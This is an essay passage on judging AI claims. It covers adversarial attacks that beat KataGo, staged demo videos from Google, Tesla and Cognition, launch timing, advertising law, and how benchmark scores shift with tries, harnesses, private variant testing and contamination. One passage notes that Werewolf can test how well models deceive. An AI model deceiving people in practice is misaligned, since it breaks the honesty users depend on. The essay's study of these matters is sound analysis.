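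KataGo's developers began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. A year later, the researchers found two ways to beat the strongest version. One was a modified form of the original strategy. The other, which *Positional adversarial training* calls the "gift attack", leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The researchers then repeatedly trained new adversaries and retrained KataGo against them. The final program resisted the original attack, but a new variant still beat it about 90% of the time. Replacing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

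Champions had missed this weakness partly because a strong player has no reason to let an opponent surround a group in the hope that the opponent will misjudge a ring, since a competent human would just defend the ring. Lee also had only five games to look for errors, while the adversary had millions of practice games against a copy of its target. A champion match is therefore good evidence of how a system performs against skilled, normal play, but poor evidence of how it performs against someone who can study it at leisure and wants to make it fail. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders couldn't run the same experiment on it, but AlphaGo probably had some version of the problem, since the attack carried over to other programs built on similar principles.

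### From games to useful work

IBM presented Watson's victory as the start of a business in medicine. The tasks look similar because a doctor with a list of symptoms also has to find the best answer in a large body of text. After the match, IBM worked with leading American cancer hospitals on systems that would recommend treatments. One of them, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, spent about $62 million on its system and shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's cancer recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business.

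According to Hsu, Watson had difficulty drawing insights from new medical literature, and it couldn't compare a new patient with earlier ones to find patterns. Both tasks are harder than answering a *Jeopardy!* clue, which contains everything a contestant needs and has one short answer that the producers already know. IBM could test each change to Watson on thousands of old clues. In medicine, a patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, specialists may disagree about the right treatment, and the outcome may take years to appear. Watson's victory was evidence that it could find facts in text, but it was almost no evidence that it could handle these difficulties.

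AlphaGo was no more useful than Watson, except to Go players. Hassabis told reporters after Lee's match that he hoped to apply its techniques to translation, smartphone assistants and health care. Translation and assistants have improved greatly, but mostly through language models, which owe much more to other research than to AlphaGo. AlphaGo's first direct successors also played games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Hsu notes that AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish while searching about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to search for formal proofs.

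The best-known success that people trace to AlphaGo is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The two systems are only loosely connected. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had already measured, rather than by playing against itself. Their main similarities are that they came from the same laboratory, use deep learning, and address a problem with a clear measure of success.

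That last similarity probably explains much of the contrast with Watson. Protein researchers had a large collection of known structures and a regular contest in which programs predicted unpublished ones. Cancer treatment has no comparable collection or contest. In 2011 or 2016, asking which useful problems could be scored like a game would have been a better way to predict what a winning system would lead to than asking how impressive its victory was.

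### The matches of 2025 and 2026

Specialised programs are so far ahead of human champions at chess and Go that people would learn very little from another even match. Recent events have instead compared AI systems with each other, given the human a head start, or tested a general system on a game it was not built to play.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, took the first approach with Game Arena in August 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that models may have memorised the answers to ordinary benchmarks, whereas a game gets harder as the opponents improve. It also says that a specialised chess program would beat every general-purpose model. Eight general-purpose models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, played a knockout chess tournament with at most four games per round. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in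 the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

The knockout was mainly entertainment, as the organisers openly acknowledged. They based the official ranking on a separate competition in which every model played every other model. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that each pair played at least 40 games, and that the models received only text and used no chess tools. This arrangement is sensible because it gives the public a winner to watch and researchers a large enough sample to draw conclusions from.

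In February 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is secretly a werewolf. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) says that Werewolf can also test how well models deceive others and detect deception, without real consequences. Kelly calls the platform independent, but Google owns Kaggle and enters its own models. Two of those models led both the chess and the Werewolf rankings at the time, and the three days of broadcasts were due to end with a chess match between them. Google has published the code that runs the games, so outsiders can check for unfair treatment, but the company still helps decide which games to add and when to publicise the results.

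In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against the AI program KataGo in Seoul. The match was meant to show how close the best human could get with a two-stone head start, and no AI company was using it to promote a product. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game, in which KataGo's second move, the third of the game, upset all his preparation, but he won the other two. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports a prize of 250 million won and a car.

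How impressive this was depends on the handicap. Lantz, in *go lives*, describes two stones as a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start. But 凤凰网 puts Shin's lead at the start of the final game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%, so the head start would be nearly decisive between equal players. KataGo had still overwhelmed other professionals with the same advantage, and few people expected Shin to win the match. The result suggests that he is less than two stones weaker than KataGo under these time limits, which three losses in even games would not have shown.

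PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits Shin's head start of extra stones. The article also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although an amateur had already beaten it without extra stones by copying the adversary's strategy.

Elon Musk's November 2025 challenge to the world's best League of Legends team is closer to the old matches. He proposed that they play Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, in 2026. According to GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI*, the model would have to watch the monitor through a camera with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. These rules would prevent the main complaints about AlphaStar. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Musk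 also said Grok 5 could play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. If that is true, a victory would be much stronger evidence of general ability than OpenAI Five's was, because OpenAI trained that system for months on Dota 2 alone.

The world champions, T1, accepted at once, and a founder of the game's publisher offered to discuss it. But Sheep Esports noted that Musk hadn't set a date or said which players would take part, and the match appears not to have happened by early December 2026. Without a date or signed terms, xAI would lose little if the year ended without a match, so the challenge itself is weak evidence that Grok 5 could win.

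## Launch events and demonstration videos

At a launch event, the company that built the system also chooses the questions it answers, and if the company films the demonstration, it can pick the best take. DeepMind had less control over AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, because it couldn't choose its opponent's moves or replay the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost.

Filming extra takes can hide a large difference in reliability between systems. If a demonstration has eight steps, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all eight in 43% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 70% of the time will do so in 6%. A live audience has a fair chance of telling the two apart. On film they can look identical, because five takes give the better system a 94% chance of at least one perfect run, and 50 takes give the worse one a 95% chance. Viewers who don't know the number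 of takes learn only that the system sometimes works.

Live events are riskier for the company than recorded videos. At Meta's launch of new smart glasses in September 2025, a chef on stage asked the glasses' assistant how to start a sauce, and it kept answering as if he had already mixed the ingredients. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, later explained that the chef's command had started the assistant on every pair of glasses in the building, overloading a development server that Meta had set aside for the demonstration. The failure was decent evidence that the event was live, but customers would never have used that server. Filming in advance is safer only if somebody checks the result. Google's early 2023 advertisement for its chatbot Bard, for example, contained a factual error.

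### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini models with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and chat aloud about what it saw. Google's staff had actually shown it still images and typed their prompts, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

The typed prompts also contained help that viewers didn't see. In one scene, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post that Google published the same day, shows that staff gave Gemini pictures of all three hand signs together and added "Hint: it's a game." When they showed it only the fist, Gemini interpreted it as a person knocking on a door. In another scene, Gemini seems to work out what a rubber duck is made of after hearing it squeak, but staff had typed that it squeaked. Gemini also appears to invent a geography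 game whose rules Google had written. For a trick with a ball under three cups, staff told Gemini where the ball started and worked through two swaps as examples. Chen admits that Gemini still made mistakes, including when the person swapped two empty cups.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference that the Gemini video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Gemini could do a version of nearly everything in the video, but this defence is weak because the editing concealed that the model needed hints and couldn't follow live speech and video. Those limits matter a great deal to anyone planning to use it. Google did disclose some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and that the description had a fuller explanation and a link to Chen's post below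 a "more" button.

In spring 2025, about 16 months after the video, Google began releasing an assistant that could discuss a live camera view. The video was therefore a reasonable forecast of Gemini's later abilities, though it poorly described what the model could do at the time.

### Prototypes and best takes

Tesla had defended an earlier video as a forecast. The October 2016 video showed a Model X driving itself through traffic, and its opening text said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to Claims Journal, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a 2022 deposition that the car wasn't using technology Tesla had deployed, and that the system couldn't do some of what the video showed, such as stopping at a red light. Fortune (2023) adds that the car hit a fence during test runs. Elluswamy said the purpose was to portray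 "what was possible to build into the system". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had reportedly told staff that he would present the video that way, but The Drive points out that the opening text was in the present tense. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat.

The dispute over Cognition's March 2024 demonstration of Devin was mainly about what counted as success. The startup called Devin the first AI software engineer, and one video showed it doing a paid job from Upwork, a site for freelancers. Carl Brown, a programmer, compared the video with the customer's advertisement, which asked for instructions for setting up some software. Devin instead wrote code and then fixed errors it had introduced. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that the customer later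 backed Brown's account.

Cognition had also published a much more modest figure, saying that Devin resolved about 14% of the issues in a standard software test without help. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), by users at the research lab Answer.AI, reports that Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks (15%) and failed at 14, with 3 inconclusive. The tasks differed from those in Cognition's test, so the similar success rates may be a coincidence. Still, someone who ignored the video and read the score would have had roughly the right expectations. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so neither figure describes them now.

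The showcase films for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, show how much skilled users can add. Shy Kids, a trio from Toronto, made the best known, *Air Head*, about a man with a balloon for a head. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) disclosed that the artists had edited their films, but not how much footage they had discarded. Patrick Cederberg, a member of the trio, guessed in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024) that they had generated 300 times as much footage as they used. He also mentioned "hundreds" of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds each, for a minute and a half of finished footage. Those figures imply a ratio of roughly 20 to 220.

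The trio rejected nearly everything Sora made. The balloon sometimes came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it, and they had to remove unwanted details with other software. They still finished the film in about two weeks, so it was good evidence that Sora could help professionals, but much weaker evidence of what someone would get by typing a prompt and keeping the first result.

### Robots with remote operators

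At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Musk didn't tell the crowd that people were helping to control the robots, although one robot's operator admitted it when a guest asked. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots walked on their own but staff remotely controlled some of their other actions.

A remotely controlled demonstration still shows that the robot's hands and motors are good enough for an operator to pour a drink with them. But a household or factory robot also has to understand a request and decide how to carry it out, and the operators did much of that for Optimus.

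The robotics company 1X was more open in October 2025, when it began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal reported that an operator had controlled Neo during every task she saw, and the company acknowledged that early buyers would sometimes need to let operators see into their homes. Buyers could therefore judge the hardware without attributing the operator's skill to the robot.

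### How long users wait

| System | First shown | Available to users | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 10 months |
| Devin | 12 March 2024 | December 2024 | 9 months |
| GPT-4o's voice mode | 13 May 2024 | Late July for a few subscribers, late September for most | 2½ to 4½ months |
| Apple's personalised Siri | 10 June 2024 | 14 September 2026 | 27 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | The same day | None |
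| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | The same day, by invitation | None |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they don't show how long the wait usually is. Companies often give several reasons for a delay. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that it needed to improve the voice mode's refusals and the user experience, and prepare its infrastructure for millions of people. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, gave similar reasons for Sora's delay, citing model quality, safety and computing power, according to Digital Trends. Safety is the most flattering of these reasons and is easy to claim, so what changed before release is better evidence of why a company waited.

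OpenAI released a different version of Sora from the one it had previewed. *Sora is here* (2024) describes the released version, Sora Turbo, as "significantly faster" and says the company was still working to make the technology affordable. Cederberg had waited 10 to 20 minutes for each clip, and a model that slow would have been very hard to offer to millions of subscribers. OpenAI also did some safety work, including limits on uploading images of people, but it could have put those limits on the slower model, so cost was probably a large part of the delay. The product wasn't finished either, since OpenAI acknowledged that Sora Turbo often got physics wrong.

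The wait gave competitors time to catch up. KrASIA reports that Chinese video generators such as Kling gained international recognition in the meantime. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026.

Apple delayed its new Siri mostly because it didn't work well enough. The company had shown an assistant that could use personal information and act across several apps, then advertised it with the iPhone 16. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the assistant was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, replied in June 2025 that the company had filmed working software, but it wasn't reliable enough to release. Both accounts can be true, because a company can film a perfect demonstration of a system that fails a third of the time. eWeek's *New Siri Delayed Again as Apple Preps Broader AI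 Changes* later reported that the assistant was still slow and sometimes mishandled requests.

Apple showed the assistant again in June 2026, under the name Siri AI. This time developers could test it the same day, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), so the audience did not have to rely on a video. The public release followed in September. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple had by then used Google's Gemini models in training. Customers therefore never received the system shown in the 2024 video.

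iPhone users in the European Union had to wait longer. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and says regulators rejected its proposals for supporting rival assistants. Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs there, so an unfinished assistant is an unlikely explanation for this delay. Whether the law left Apple no choice is harder to tell from the company's own account.

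### Launching beside a rival

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5, which could take in much more text and video at once than earlier models. OpenAI showed Sora within hours and drew much of the attention. In May, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice mode the day before Google's annual developer conference, where Google presented a similar assistant. Many observers concluded that OpenAI was trying to upstage Google.

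The May date is much better evidence of deliberate timing than the February one. If two companies each make ten large announcements a year on random working days, there is about a one-in-three chance that they share at least one date. But Google had published its conference date months ahead, and the chance that one of ten random announcements falls on the day before it is only 4%. OpenAI could also easily have avoided the clash.

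Frequent releases make coincidences in timing more likely. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all announced new models. That November, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released major models within eight days. The companies may have been watching one another, or they may all have wanted to release before the end of the year.

There is sometimes direct evidence that a company changed its schedule. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned to release coding models at 10 a.m. on 5 February 2026, and that Anthropic then moved its release 15 minutes earlier. Such a small change has no obvious technical reason, so Anthropic probably wanted to go first.

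OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, less than two weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in development for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. Even if both statements are true, rivalry could still have affected the date, since a company can release a finished model early.

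### What advertising law forbids

American law can treat a staged demonstration as deceptive even if the product works. In 1965 the Supreme Court considered a television advertisement in which Colgate-Palmolive's shaving cream seemed to let a razor shave sandpaper. The advertisers had used loose sand on plexiglass instead. The cream could soften sandpaper enough to shave it, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. The Court held that the undisclosed mock-up was deceptive regardless, because viewers believed they were seeing proof for themselves.

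On that reasoning, Google could not have defended the Gemini video just by proving that Gemini could identify a duck. It might have argued that its disclosures were adequate, but no authority decided the question. The advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, opened an inquiry. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and that the watchdog didn't review the claims on their merits. The video stayed online beside the post explaining how Google had made it.

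The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, has brought several AI cases over written claims. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although tests found it was 53% accurate. Neither case involved a leading developer or a staged video.

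Both customers and the advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, challenged Apple. In April 2025, the watchdog objected to an "Available Now" heading above features that Apple hadn't yet released, and found the small print inadequate. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), Apple disagreed with some findings but followed the recommendations, and had already dropped its video of the personalised Siri.

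Customers can't sue under the FTC Act, so iPhone buyers relied mainly on state consumer law. They argued that they had overpaid for phones without the promised features. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the buyers hadn't alleged that they relied on any misstatement. In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers purchases from 10 June 2024, the day Apple first showed the features, to 29 March 2025. A judge gave preliminary approval in July, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026). Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reports that buyers can claim until 21 December and that the final hearing is on 24 February 2027.

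The settlement is large, but Apple would pay less than $7 per phone, based on an estimate of 37 million eligible devices that Lake cites. The buyers' experts put the overpayment at $61.06 a phone, or nearly $2.3 billion in all, about nine times the settlement. If those estimates are right, a company that expected to settle on similar terms could still profit from advertising features before they worked, unless disappointed customers stopped buying its phones.

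## Benchmark announcements

A benchmark score is harder to stage than a video, but it still depends on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar video games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that owns the test, measured that score itself, but it also measured 62.7% for the same model with different software around it. It published both figures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

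### How testers arrive at a score

The tester has to choose the questions, the prompt wording, the model's tools and memory, the computing budget, the number of tries and how to combine their results. The developer then decides which rival models to show beside its own in the chart.

The number of answers a model can generate, the prompt, and the tools it can use can each change its benchmark score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 82.8% on the public puzzles and 75.7% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an older test made of visual puzzles. When the model could generate 1,024 answers per hidden puzzle instead of 6, its score on those puzzles rose to 87.5%. A prompt can contain a hint, as when Google staff told Gemini that three hand signs were a game. A model that can run code can check some of its answers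 before giving them.

The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 5, the same model can have any of these scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| One try | 80% |
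| At least one of five tries is right | 99.97% |
| At least three of five are right | 94% |
| All five are right | 33% |

Pass@5 is a fair measure if someone can easily pick out the right answer, for example by running software tests or a proof checker. The last row matters more for someone who wants to leave a system unattended, and some newer benchmarks test for consistency.

These formulas exaggerate the differences if some tasks are much harder than others. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 80% under every rule. Readers therefore can't convert one kind of score into another. The software developer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions from its compiled form. If every task was equally hard, the model's success rate on a single try was about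 70%. If difficulty varied, the rate could have been between 70% and 99.2%.

Testers can also give a model many tries at a question and score only its most common answer. If its wrong answers are scattered rather than repeating one mistake, a model that is right 40% of the time will nearly always give the right answer most often over 64 tries.

xAI used this method for Grok 3 in February 2025. Its launch chart gave the model 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, compared with 86.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Grok's score came from its most common answers over 64 tries, while OpenAI's model had only one try at a time. OpenAI employees complained that xAI had left out their model's 64-try score. With one try each, Grok 3 did worse than o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly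 misleading charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models with one another. Nobody showed that either score was false. The chart was misleading because it presented them as a comparison.

A benchmark score can depend heavily on how unanswered questions are counted. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), o3 on its highest setting answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, 82% of them correctly. If the other 63 count as failures, the score is about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the quickest answers tended to be the most accurate.

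Human scores also depend on the scoring rule. ARC Prize describes its tests as fully solvable by humans, but that doesn't mean a typical person gets everything right. For ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the first puzzle test, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each task and at least two solved it. This is closer to pass@k, with different people making the attempts. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC-AGI-3 scoring also penalises unnecessary moves, so a person can finish a game and still score less than 100%.

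### o3 and FrontierMath

OpenAI announced the o3 preview's ARC-AGI-1 scores during a livestream in December 2024, with ARC Prize taking part. The model scored 75.7% in one run and 87.5% in another, a large advance over GPT-4o's 5%. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second about $4,560, while a person would do a puzzle for roughly $5.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize found that it scored 41% on the model's low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products, and that customers couldn't give it as much computing power as the preview had used. The preview had also trained on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. ARC publishes these for developers to use, so this wasn't cheating, but ARC couldn't tell how much the training had helped because it had no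 version without it to compare.

The released model scored 23 to 47 points lower than the preview, depending on the settings. The preview was a better indication of what later models would achieve, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a similar score a year later for about $12 a puzzle.

At the same event, OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. The research organisation Epoch AI had built the benchmark with more than 60 mathematicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became public only when the record score was announced.

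Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch had needed the company's permission to disclose its role. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement, although the contract would have let Epoch tell them that an AI company was paying.

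Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development. There is no good evidence against either statement. But a developer with the answers can benefit without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the one that does best. The 50 reserved problems were meant as an independent check, but Epoch was still finalising them when it explained the arrangement, so they couldn't have supported the December announcement.

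Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. Epoch used a different set of problems and OpenAI had used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI had inflated its earlier figure. Still, customers received a model that was much worse at these problems than that figure had suggested.

### Llama 4 and the Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, rates models using visitors' votes instead of a fixed list of questions. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64% with a 100-point lead.

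In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the LMArena leaderboard in second place, which puzzled users who thought it was worse than several models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" and released a different one. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

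Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in a single month before the launch. The site had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the rating by about 100 points. The researchers also examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, collected random comparisons from the site to identify models under private names, and entered variants of their own. They acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

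The site's operators disputed the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to come from them, describes a test with 50 identical variants in which the differences were negligible. It objects that the researchers assumed how widely the ratings would vary, and that this assumption produced the result.

A rough calculation supports the objection as it applies to luck. After 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 8 points. The best of 10 identical variants would then be overrated by about 12 points, and the best of 50 by about 17. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, a developer would need variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of about 65 points.

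Variants tuned for different conversational styles might well differ that much. If they do, the winner is better at pleasing the site's voters, and its rating won't fall when more people vote. But it isn't necessarily better at coding or giving accurate answers. If the developer releases a different variant, as Meta did, the rating doesn't describe the model customers can use.

Arena's *Our Response* promised that the site would state clearly that every developer may test several variants. It said the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, the site would mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In the example above, 2,000 fresh votes would halve the 12-point error if the site kept the old votes and remove it if the site discarded them. The fresh votes would not correct for tuning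 to voters' tastes.

The site also said that it published scores only for models that developers released. This answer disappointed Willison because a company could still test dozens of variants and hide the results of all but one. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every result permanently, including those of private variants. Readers could then have seen how many variants a company had tested to get a winning score.

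Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is a large advantage on the leaderboard, but the experiment doesn't show that the model improved at anything else.

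### Which ARC-AGI-3 score describes the model

By December 2026, the leading models had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and much lower scores in another. The standard setup gives every model the same basic software and lets it select notes to carry forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory system. This system preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

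| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of these figures appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but it was presumably the adapter because Claude's standard score is much lower. Anthropic's Claude beats both of OpenAI's models on the standard setup but finishes behind them with the adapter, so either company could truthfully claim to lead the field by reporting only the setup that favors it.

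OpenAI had argued for its own memory settings before it had a near-perfect score. In July 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

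The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure was for the public games and Anthropic's was for ARC Prize's hidden ones, so the two tests used different games as well as different settings.

There is a good case for using the adapter's score. Customers can use the same memory settings, which OpenAI didn't design for this test. Human players could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The higher score didn't come from spending more on computing, since GPT-6 Astra's best adapter run cost about $19,000 and its best standard run cost $26,000. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup.

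The case for the standard setup is that it treats all developers alike. If each company supplies its own memory system, a difference in scores may come from that system rather than the model. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and Claude's score of 81.2% suggests this isn't unreasonable.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that all customers can use but rejects software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder, he said that different settings create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. His position seems right. The 100% score is the better guide to what a customer can get from GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these, while the 70.3% score is better for comparing it with rival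 models under equal conditions. Progress is also easier to judge within one setup. Between July and September, the score of OpenAI's best model on ARC's neutral software rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This is a large improvement, but much smaller than the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% that people got by comparing scores from different setups.

### Contamination and saturation

A score overstates ability if the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will score 20% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% on the benchmark, but only 60% on new questions of similar difficulty.

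Contamination can occur without exact copies of test questions, because a model can learn a test's format and typical tricks from public examples. ARC Prize (2025) found signs that models had learned the data format of its puzzles. Such a model may really be good at ARC puzzles but worse at unfamiliar problems than its score suggests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, where models can overfit to the subjects and styles that voters prefer.

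A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates good models. ARC Prize lists ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, it lists one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100% and another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 35%. Anyone who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would have thought these two models were equally capable.

Models now saturate benchmarks quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that every leading model scored below 1% on the benchmark. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also announced a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. ARC Prize called Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that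 require new ideas, in early 2027.

### What hidden questions and verified scores can't settle

The main protection against contamination is to keep questions secret. A developer can't train on a question it has never seen, but a tester usually has to send the question to the developer's servers to get an answer. ARC Prize requires developers to delete its questions afterwards and admits that some may still leak, which is why it calls these questions "semi-private". It reserves a more secret set for its prize competition, in which entrants' programs run offline. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

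ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it allows outside submissions' scores to differ by up to 15 points between the two sets, and it expects higher scores on the hidden games because the public ones are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games, with 13.3% compared to 7.8% on the hidden ones. That could reflect familiarity with the public games or chance, since there are only 25 public games. The 15-point allowance is too wide to distinguish these explanations when both scores are so low.

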